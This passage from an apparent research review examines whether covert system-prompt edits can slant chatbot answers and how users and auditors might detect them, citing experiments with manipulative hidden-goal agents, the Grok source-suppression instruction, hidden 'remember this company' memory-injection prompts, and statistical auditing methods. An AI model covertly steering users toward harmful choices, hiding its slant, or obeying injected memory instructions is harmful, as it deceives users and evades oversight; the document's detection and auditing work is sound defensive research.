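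When the researchers asked afterward, 54% of people who had used a partisan chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. That is a much higher rate than in the book experiment, but random yes-or-no guesses would be right half the time, so the figure means little without the share of people who suspected the neutral chatbot. The partisan versions were also not very subtle. On a standard test of political attitudes, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and 0% for the liberal one.

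People who recognized the bias shifted about as much as people who did not. This doesn't prove that recognition offers no protection, because the groups were small and participants judged the chatbot only after it had influenced them. Those it had persuaded might have been less inclined to call it biased, for example. But the result doesn't support the idea that people automatically discount a slant once they see it.

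The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques regardless of their political lean, and differed mainly in what they emphasized. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. A mayor could reasonably consider all of these, so fact-checking the advice would not have revealed the lean.

A model can also shift opinions without answering any questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favored one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterward that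 they agreed with it.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from a version of GPT-3.5 set to favor testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, these people's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list shifted opinions less.

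The second experiment involved 1,097 people and used GPT-4, whose suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Weeks earlier, the researchers had asked participants for their views on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. Opinions again moved toward the side the suggestions favored, while the control group's did not shift.

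Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced. Most also completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, even though it had. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers who use an AI assistant recall fewer ideas of their own and spend more effort evaluating and developing the assistant's. They still decide what to write, which may be why the result feels like their own opinion.

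### Advice from an agent with a hidden goal

An insider might also want the model to give advice that harms the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or emotional conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. People rated the options, discussed them with one of three agents and rated them again. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

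| Agent | Money: shifted to a harmful option | Money: mentioned an ulterior motive | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: mentioned an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for money, with harmful shifts of 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral agent. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal greatly increased harmful shifts.

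Between 76% and 87% of participants described the manipulative agents as helpful. In the emotional scenarios, participants did not mention ulterior motives significantly more often with these agents than with the neutral one. Nobody had asked them about such motives, however, so some may have had suspicions they did not mention.

Adding psychological tactics didn't increase the share of harmful shifts, but it may have made the agent easier to spot. In the money scenarios, the percentages work out to about 11 of 38 people mentioning a motive with the tactics, compared with 5 without them, a difference that could be chance. If it is real, a manipulator would do better to give the model a goal and let it choose the methods. Money questions also produced more harmful shifts and more suspicion than emotional ones, so users' suspicion didn't mean the manipulation had failed.

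### What makes people suspicious

People recognize manipulation much more often when they can compare answers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 read 11 pairs of replies. Each pair answered the same request, but one reply used a manipulative technique. Participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, or 83%. The paper also says that each person recognized about 7.5 techniques on average, which would be only 68%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Even the lower figure is well above the rates in live conversations.

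Participants found some techniques far more obvious than others. One reply answered a question about bedtime lighting with a list of priced products, and 91% of them recognized the brand favoritism. Many also objected to a politically slanted answer about an election. Only half recognized excessive flattery, which resembles a chatbot's ordinary politeness. People tended to miss manipulation when they were concentrating on the task or trusted the model more than their own judgment.

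The interviews made the slant easier to recognize because the interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, and participants could compare the slanted reply with a neutral one. Users of a tampered chatbot would normally have neither aid. The study therefore shows that many people can recognize a slant when prompted to look for it, but they could still miss it while shopping or writing.

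Blatant wording also helps people notice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried out a manipulative agent on 12 people, who often recognized its intent without help. One had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but could not tell how. The researchers made the agent subtler for their main experiment. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found that an openly persuasive agent aroused more suspicion than one that concealed its aim.

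The evidence is mixed on whether prior knowledge of AI helps people notice slanted answers. Some of Tang and colleagues' more experienced participants recognized the advertising immediately. They could roughly compare it with how chatbots usually behave, and one explained that "most LLMs do not do that". In Shi and colleagues' interviews, however, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge had no clear relation to how much they recognized. Fisher and colleagues found that participants with such knowledge were somewhat less influenced in a few comparisons, but the knowledge may not have caused the difference because it was not assigned at random, and people can be less influenced without noticing more.

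Knowledge of the subject should matter more, because it lets a person see what an answer leaves out. None of these experiments varied how much participants knew about the subject. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people had thought about, so their results may overstate how easily a chatbot could move people on familiar issues.

People with opposing views are probably also more likely to object to a slant. The Transmitter describes a study in which people often called chatbots "objective" or "fair" even when the chatbots merely echoed their views. If people treat agreement as balance, they will have trouble seeing a slant toward their own side. Some of Fisher and colleagues' participants argued with the chatbot when it contradicted them. Democrats and Republicans recognized bias at the same overall rate, but that rate doesn't show whether people were better at recognizing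 a lean they opposed. Disagreement did not prevent influence, since Democrats moved toward the conservative chatbot's budget and Republicans toward the liberal one's.

### Whether warnings help

Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, whether the warning came before they wrote or immediately afterward. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, is quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* as saying that "nothing helped". The result suggests that people don't miss a slant simply because they don't expect one.

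In the book experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with a real drop of about 12 points or with none, so labels may still help somewhat. They clearly did more to help people notice the promotion than resist it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to the agent's arguments, so they could know a book was sponsored and still believe the chatbot when it called the book a perfect match.

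People may also overlook a label. Roughly half of the participants in Tang and colleagues' labeled groups said they had not noticed the "sponsored" icon. Only a handful clicked on it, fewer than asked the chatbot to remove the ads. The label did make participants trust the chatbot less.

The main contrary result comes from Smith and colleagues. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging high-risk financial decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tagged manipulative replies from then on. Users who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

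People's belief in the statement the agent was promoting rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller rise. People with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30 for those without it. A rating of 4.30 is barely above the midpoint, so unaided users did not, on average, clearly regard the advice as biased.

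DISARM may have worked better than the other warnings because it showed people which words were meant to sway them, and in which direction. Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased text, as DISARM's did, but timing alone can't explain the difference because the labels in the book experiment also appeared during the conversation. Alternatively, people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been reluctant to report that it had succeeded.

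It isn't clear which part of the interface produced the effect, because the researchers tested all of it together. The tags may matter less than they seem to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o, some with hidden goals, and measured how far people's beliefs moved. They then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation, and the amount detected did not correlate with the size of the change in belief. If the number of tactics is a poor guide to influence, naming the agent's goal may be more useful than labeling its tactics.

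Only 4.6% of DISARM users' messages questioned the agent's motives, while 28.4% disputed what it said and about 40% simply carried on the conversation. This may make manipulation harder to discover, because a person who disputes one claim and moves on may never tell anyone that the chatbot itself seems slanted.

DISARM worked by reading the agent's plan, which listed the tactic and hidden goal for each reply, so it would not be available to users of a chatbot that an insider had tampered with. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels matched those of human annotators little more often than chance. The two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

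### How closely the experiments resemble an edited prompt

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled instructions that the user could not see, as an insider would. But they introduced the slant in different ways, and some of the tasks had little in common with using a general chatbot.

| Experiment | How the slant got in | Main differences from an insider's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Instructions to a shopping agent | A single task, with products chosen at random |
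| Sabour and colleagues | A hidden goal given to an advice agent | Hypothetical choices, with options that were plainly worse |
| Smith and colleagues | A hidden goal and a list of tactics | At least seven messages on one topic, and a goal harmful to the user |
| Tang and colleagues | Instructions to promote a particular product | A new product when the topic changed, and very frequent ads |
| Fisher and colleagues | Hidden text added to each user message | An old model and little-known topics |
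| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted autocomplete | The user wrote the text, with no conversation |
| Shi and colleagues | Replies that the researchers wrote | No live chatbot, and a neutral reply for comparison |

The book experiment is probably the closest match for a quiet edit, because newer models were told to favor something and, in one version, to hide it. Choosing a novel is a low-stakes decision, though, and people may be less easily led on subjects they care about. Fisher and colleagues' experiment is closer to political tampering. To users, its hidden text was indistinguishable from a system prompt, although a model may weight the two differently. The autocomplete studies are less comparable. They show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, but not how they would react to slanted answers from a chatbot.

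Real users could also notice more or less often than participants in these experiments did. Participants knew they were in a study, and Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. But participants used the system only once, for a few minutes. Someone who used the same chatbot for months would have more chances to notice a pattern and could compare answers with friends.

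Even if many users did notice a slant, their complaints might not reveal it. Suppose 10% of users call a chatbot biased before an edit and 15% do so afterward, roughly the difference between neutral and concealed persuasion in the book experiment. Two-thirds of the later complaints would have come in anyway. Anyone who had counted complaints before the edit could see the increase, but anyone else would see only the usual complaints about bias.

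## Whether a prompt can quietly bias the choice of sources

If a chatbot searches the web, an insider can slant its answers by influencing what it reads, as well as by telling it which conclusion to favor.

### Where an instruction can act during a search

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot with web search what the city's short-term rental rule would do. The model first writes one or more search queries. A query about the cost of complying with the rule will bring up different pages from a query about fires in rented apartments. The search engine then returns a list of results. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping and research agents that received up to ten results at a time, each with a title, some text and a web address. The model then decides which results to use, how much weight to give each one and which to cite.

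One line in the system prompt can affect all of these decisions, but it can't change how the search engine ranks pages or create a suitable page if none exists.

Small preferences can add up over several steps. Suppose the owners' association and the fire department have each published the same number of useful pages, but an association page is 1.5 times as likely to get through each of three steps: the search finds it, the model reads it and the model cites it. The answer will then cite about 3.4 times as many association pages as fire department pages (1.5³ ≈ 3.4), or about 77% of the total. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared AI and traditional search on 11,000 real queries, found that biases in source selection compounded when AI systems wrote their answers.

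A model can also retrieve both sides and use only one, so a balanced set of search results doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, two documents that supported incompatible answers. The model could process the disagreement and still give a one-sided answer, even when the prompt asked it to disclose conflicts. Larger models may do better.

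The resident sees only the finished answer and its citations. Every cited page may be real and accurately reported, but the resident can't see which pages the model never opened. Asking another chatbot is an imperfect check, because *Answer Bubbles* found that different systems could return very different sources for the same query without any tampering.

### Grok and the sources on Musk and Trump

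The clearest real case is the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt. xAI had just released Grok 3, and users found that it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On February 23, an X user known as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post reproduced by Latin Times, Walls wrote that the line came from the part of the prompt "that returns search results".

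Users discovered the edit by reading the instruction itself, though reports differ slightly on how they found it. Al-Sibai writes in *Get Grokked* that a user asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and demanded to see its instructions. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) says that users turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning, and saw the instruction quoted there. Both accounts may be true, since several people were testing Grok that weekend.

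The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) quotes a Business Insider report in which Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title of biggest disinformation spreader, while its reasoning showed an instruction to ignore sources that said he spread disinformation. Someone who read only the answer would hardly have suspected that anyone was protecting Musk.

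Babuschkin confirmed the edit the same day. He said the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had not been involved. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that the review process reportedly missed the change before a larger update. That would mean the review failed, not that an employee bypassed it.

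Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the value of openness. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should", he wrote in a post quoted by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. But the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident. xAI did not promise to publish its prompts on GitHub until May, so in February its openness consisted mainly of Grok revealing the prompt when users pressed it.

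xAI removed the line quickly. When Nolan put the question to Grok, it said that Musk amplified disinformation but was not "the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme". MacRumors also found Grok mentioning both men again.

This case counts against the idea that tampering is exposed by its crude effects. The instruction was blunt, but the reports don't describe Grok bringing up misinformation in unrelated answers, such as those about cooking or sports. In May, by contrast, Grok brought up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The earlier instruction's position in the search part of the prompt may have helped prevent this, as may its narrow wording, which told Grok what to disregard and gave it no new subject to raise.

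The case is weaker evidence that such an edit can last. Grok 3 had been available for only about a week, and the question about misinformation was already popular. If the instruction had remained, somebody might have compared the new answers with the earlier ones that named Musk outright. The instruction also didn't work very well, since Grok kept naming Musk as a contender. An edit can stay within its subject partly because it has little effect on that subject.

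Instructions of this form also have innocent uses. In July 2025, after Grok began giving its surname as "MechaHitler", xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt, which Willison reproduced, saying that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. The line tells the model to distrust a class of sources on one subject, but its purpose was to fix a fault.

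### Changing which news sources a model trusts

A short instruction can change how a model rates a news outlet's credibility. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate news websites from 0 to 1. The latest version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In some runs, they added one sentence to the system prompt to tell the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican.

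Yang and Menczer subtracted human experts' ratings of 2,683 sites from the models' ratings, then checked whether the difference was larger for left-leaning or right-leaning sites. All nine models favored right-leaning sites when assigned the Republican identity, and all but o1-mini favored left-leaning sites when assigned the Democratic one. Seven also favored left-leaning sites without an assigned identity, so an insider who wanted that slant would have been strengthening an existing tendency.

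The experiment shows that a single sentence can shift a model's judgment of thousands of sites without naming any of them. But the models saw only each site's address, not its articles. They also rated sites rather than writing answers, and a lower rating might have little effect on a search if the page were plainly the most relevant one. The main comparison across models used t-statistics, which measure how clearly two groups differ but not how large the difference is.

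*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested how models choose between actual news articles. The researchers gave 12 models, most of them small, three articles on each of 3,855 news events and had them choose one. The articles came from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Many of the models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably toward the articles that now carried the favored names.

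An instruction not to favor any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it. A more specific instruction worked better in a second test, in which the models chose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when instructed to prioritize price. Instructing it to prioritize delivery speed raised the rate at which it picked the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

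Khan and colleagues also found that a model's stated source preferences often differed from its actual choices. A user who asks a chatbot which news outlets it trusts might therefore learn little about which ones it will use.

### A false assumption about a shop

Song and colleagues came closer to an insider's edit with a system prompt that made a claim about a particular source. They first measured which websites 12 models favored when searching for products, hotels and research papers. To rule out the search requirements and list position as explanations, they compared items that met the same requirements and showed each item in every position. Every model favored some sources and avoided others. All 12 favored Walmart, for example, but only two favored Target.

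They then gave five of the models pairs of products, one from a favored retailer and one from a retailer the model tended to avoid. One version of the system prompt stated that the retailer had no bearing on price, and another that the less favored retailer usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model still picked the product from the favored retailer.

| Model | No added statement | "Retailer has no bearing on price" | "The other retailer is usually cheap" |
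|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, giving a model a reason to choose differently worked better than asking it to set a preference aside, which had little effect. The reason lowered the favored retailer's share by 7 to 23 percentage points, but that retailer still won more than half the time in every case.

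Song and colleagues suspected that models relied on assumptions about a retailer when a listing left out something the shopper had asked about, such as the price. When they added the same suitable price to both listings, the favored retailer's share fell by 3 to 28 points. If this carries over to news, an instruction about an outlet's reliability would probably matter more when the pages leave a question open than when they plainly state the answer. However, the experiment tested shopping choices and did not ask models to judge political claims.

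The same study shows why a source preference is poor evidence of tampering, since the models already had preferences strong enough to outweigh quality. In one comparison, the worse product met one requirement fewer than the better one, and the researchers counted only cases in which the agent picked exactly one of the two. When the worse product came from a favored source and the better one from a disfavored source, agents typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, they picked it 2% of the time.

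Ordinary training can create such preferences too. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop's name accompanied the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. An outsider who found that a chatbot strongly favored one newspaper would have to consider this explanation before blaming a hidden prompt.

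### A list of trusted websites

Companies can also put a list of approved sources in a prompt for good reasons. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested such a list by asking the same questions with and without it. The list raised the share of citations that went to listed websites from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183). Most citations still went elsewhere, and the list did not keep weak sources out of the service's answers.

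An insider could use the list to bias an answer's sources quietly, but the effect would be weak. In an answer with ten citations, the list would add about one from an approved website. Few readers would notice the extra citation, and many would not be swayed by it. It could still matter if it were the only one to present a particular view.

The researchers found that small technical differences could affect citations as much as the list did. The live service and the trial used the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but they ran a few days apart and the trial collected citations in a different format. The trial rarely cited the Icelandic station Útvarp Saga but regularly cited the public broadcaster RÚV, a pattern the live service had not shown. Someone who saw such a change in a chatbot's citations could easily mistake it for the result of an edit to the prompt.

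None of these experiments tested whether an instruction about sources would intrude on unrelated answers. It may intrude less than an instruction to discuss a subject, because models can favor a source where it is relevant without favoring it everywhere. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on health papers, but only 19% of the time when it was on computer vision papers. An instructed preference might behave differently from one learned in training. Even if it spread to unrelated answers, though, the reader would see an ordinary citation rather than a sudden paragraph about farm attacks.

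### Companies that asked assistants to remember them

Outside companies have already tried to make chatbots favor them as sources. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company favorably. The companies hid these prompts behind helpful-looking features, such as buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button produced a summary, but it also sent the assistant a request to remember the company, for example as a trusted source for future answers.

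People outside the AI companies made these attempts without editing a system prompt. If an attempt succeeded, the assistant stored the instruction in its memory of that one user. The user could usually find and delete it in the settings, which users can't do with a system prompt.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's recommendations. It says the attempts varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. The findings are therefore better evidence of the companies' motives than of their success. All the companies were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for creating the links were free to download.

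Microsoft discovered the campaign by searching links for suspicious text, rather than relying on users to notice that an assistant kept recommending the same company. People also found the February edit to Grok by reading the instruction. The companies behind the campaign had to send their instructions through links that a security team could inspect, whereas an insider's edit stays on the AI company's own systems.

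### What checking the links would catch

Users can find real faults by opening the pages a chatbot cites. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of citations in AI search answers distorted their sources and that 27.1% came from sources unsuited to the subject. Up to 90% of users got at least one citation with such a fault. Because these faults are common even without tampering, finding one is almost no evidence that an insider has edited the prompt.

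The little evidence here on whether readers care about sources is indirect. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction with an answer. If many users had checked the sources and objected to poor or partisan ones, satisfaction would probably have been lower with those answers. But users can open a link and still like the answer, so satisfaction doesn't measure how often they check.

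Even a resident who opened every link in the answer about the rental rule would see only the sources the model had included. To find a fire department report it had left out, the resident would have to run a separate search or already know whom to ask. An ordinary search engine could help, but a mismatch between its results and the model's sources would not by itself show bias, because such mismatches are normal. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 37% of the domains in AI search results were absent from traditional ones.

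## Whether auditors can detect what users miss

Someone who asks a chatbot about the rental rule once or twice can't tell a slant from ordinary variation between replies, but an auditor who asks hundreds of times may be able to.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose that 50% of a chatbot's answers about the rule favor the property owners before an edit and 60% do so afterward. Call these shares p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift needs n answers in each batch:

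n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. By this formula, the auditor needs about 390 answers from before the edit and 390 from after it. If the share rises only to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,560 in each batch, because halving the shift roughly quadruples the required sample.

If a user saw ten answers before the edit and ten after, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the owners' side came up less often after the edit. The user would then have the wrong impression of which side the edit favored.

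| Answers in each batch | Smallest shift from 50% that the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 percentage points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,560 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points |

Only the company is likely to have a million answers on one subject. Outsiders can afford to collect a few thousand, which is enough to detect a modest slant but not a very faint one.

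These figures hold only if the answers are independent and every label is correct. If a labeler gets 10% of answers wrong at random, a 10-point shift looks like an 8-point shift, and the auditor needs about 610 answers per batch. Testing many subjects also requires larger samples. An auditor who tests 20 subjects at the 5% level should expect one false alarm per round even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold of 0.25% per subject reduces that to one false alarm every 20 rounds, but raises the sample from 390 to about 740 for each subject.

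### A test that needs no theory of the slant

An auditor may not know which slant to count. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) designed a test, Prompt Detective, that compares whole answers instead. They wanted to help companies find out whether someone had copied a private system prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to detect political and religious steering, and describe these steps:

1. The auditor writes several questions and collects the same number of answers to each, once from the original system and once from the system under suspicion.
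2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch, which gives two vectors, μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity, μ₁·μ₂ / (|μ₁||μ₂|). A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, the auditor pools the answers from both batches, shuffles them and deals them into two new batches. The auditor then computes the similarity again, and repeats this many times.
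5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the new batches are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If it is below 5%, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

The shuffling shows how far apart two batches would be by chance alone. It takes place within each question because answers about schools differ from answers about surveillance, and a batch with more of one kind would look different just because of its mix of topics.

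Kröger and Barkett tried the test on pairs of prompts. In most pairs, one prompt was neutral and the other added a bias. In the rest, the two were identical, so any alarm would be false.

| Experiment | Model | Biased prompts detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
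| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Edited Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

The political experiment is the most relevant to covert tampering. Each biased prompt told the model to sympathize with one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's campaign, but not to state this view openly. The five test questions covered general topics such as inequality, education and national identity, and none mentioned a conspiracy theory. The test still missed only one of 186 biased prompts across the three models.

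The test succeeded because the instructions overgeneralized. A belief about one alleged plot changed answers about schools and government, and the change was large enough to measure even though the model was told to hide its source. This is good evidence that auditors can detect an edit from its effects on other topics, even when those effects are too faint for a reader to recognize. But if an instruction about short-term rentals affected only answers about rentals, the test's five general political questions would not reveal it, and the auditor would have to ask about rentals.

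The Grok experiment used a real system prompt, which is much longer than the one or two sentences in the other experiments. But all 37 biased comparisons used the same edit, which Kröger and Barkett wrote by hand. The edit openly favored a conservative Christian worldview and changed the prompt in five places. The perfect score shows that the test reliably detects that edit, but not how well it would detect a single mild sentence. Kröger and Barkett could not use the prompt behind the "white genocide" replies because xAI never released it.

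The test is also too sensitive to harmless changes. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. The test would therefore raise frequent false alarms on a product whose maker edits the prompt several times a week. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties to see whether a change has a political direction. However, existing methods for this comparison may be too expensive to run often and may miss small changes of emphasis.

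### Keeping a baseline before anyone needs it

Both approaches require answers from before the edit, so someone has to collect them before anyone has reason to suspect manipulation. This is practical only if routine monitoring takes few resources.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model served through an API. The method sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests and uses a shuffling test to compare two periods. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or $332 for two older methods. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

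The team then monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, including one involving Grok 4. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

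None of this shows tampering, since the method cannot distinguish a new prompt from new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues also tested its sensitivity on changes to the models' weights, not on prompt edits. In principle a prompt edit should shift the same probabilities, because the prompt is part of the model's input. Access is a bigger difficulty, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, returned these probabilities. An API monitor could also have missed the May 2025 edit to the prompt of Grok's bot on X.

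*You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The test detected changes caused by subtle prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider slips into the model's input. The paper suggests that developers share their samples through community observatories so that they don't each have to pay for their own baseline. According to MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a project led by MIT researchers has begun to document what major AI systems tell people about elections. Its records could serve as a baseline on that subject, but they would not help with the rental rule.

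### Judging answers without a baseline

If nobody kept the earlier answers, an auditor can still examine the current ones for signs of manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well language models do this as judges. In one setting, the judge was told which of the ten types of manipulation to look for, and in another it received definitions of all ten. In the hardest setting, it had no definitions and had to decide whether each answer was manipulative in any way, when half of them were.

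| Judge | Type known: missed / false alarms | Ten definitions: missed / false alarms | No definitions: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |

GPT-4.1's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge, fell from 0.89 when it was told the type of manipulation to 0.77 when it was given no definitions. Without definitions, o3 missed over half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the harmless ones. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, since an answer could contain a second kind of manipulation that the researchers had not labeled, but that can't explain the misses.

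The newest of these judges, GPT-5.4, is no longer a leading model, and its successors may do better. However, its results were mixed compared with GPT-4.1's. Without definitions, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulation. When the researchers read the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, they found that it often explained away manipulative answers as harmless.

When manipulation is rare, these error rates would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 1% of answers contained manipulation, GPT-4.1's error rates without definitions imply that only about one in 25 of its flags would be correct.

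An auditor with a baseline can use even this poor judge to detect a change. Suppose an edit makes 10% of answers manipulative, up from none. GPT-4.1, given no definitions, would flag about 19% of answers before the edit and 25% after it. The auditor could not trust any single flag, but could detect the increase with about 720 answers from each period. This calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rate in both periods and recognizes the new manipulation as well as it recognized the overt manipulation in the experiment. Detecting a subtle slant would take a larger sample, perhaps much larger.

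Srivastav and colleagues also found all ten types in ordinary deployed models that they had not altered. For each type, they put five questions to three models, and every model gave at least one answer of that type. The questions were designed to provoke such answers, so the result doesn't show how common they are. But because unaltered models can give politically manipulative answers, an auditor can't conclude from such an answer alone that a model has been tampered with.

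### From a shift to its cause

An auditor who has shown that a chatbot's answers shifted toward the owners' side still has to find out why. Camargo argues that the answers alone are not enough to identify the cause, and lists eight parts of a deployed system that could be responsible, including the original training, later fine-tuning, the system prompt, document retrieval and the settings that control how the system picks each token.

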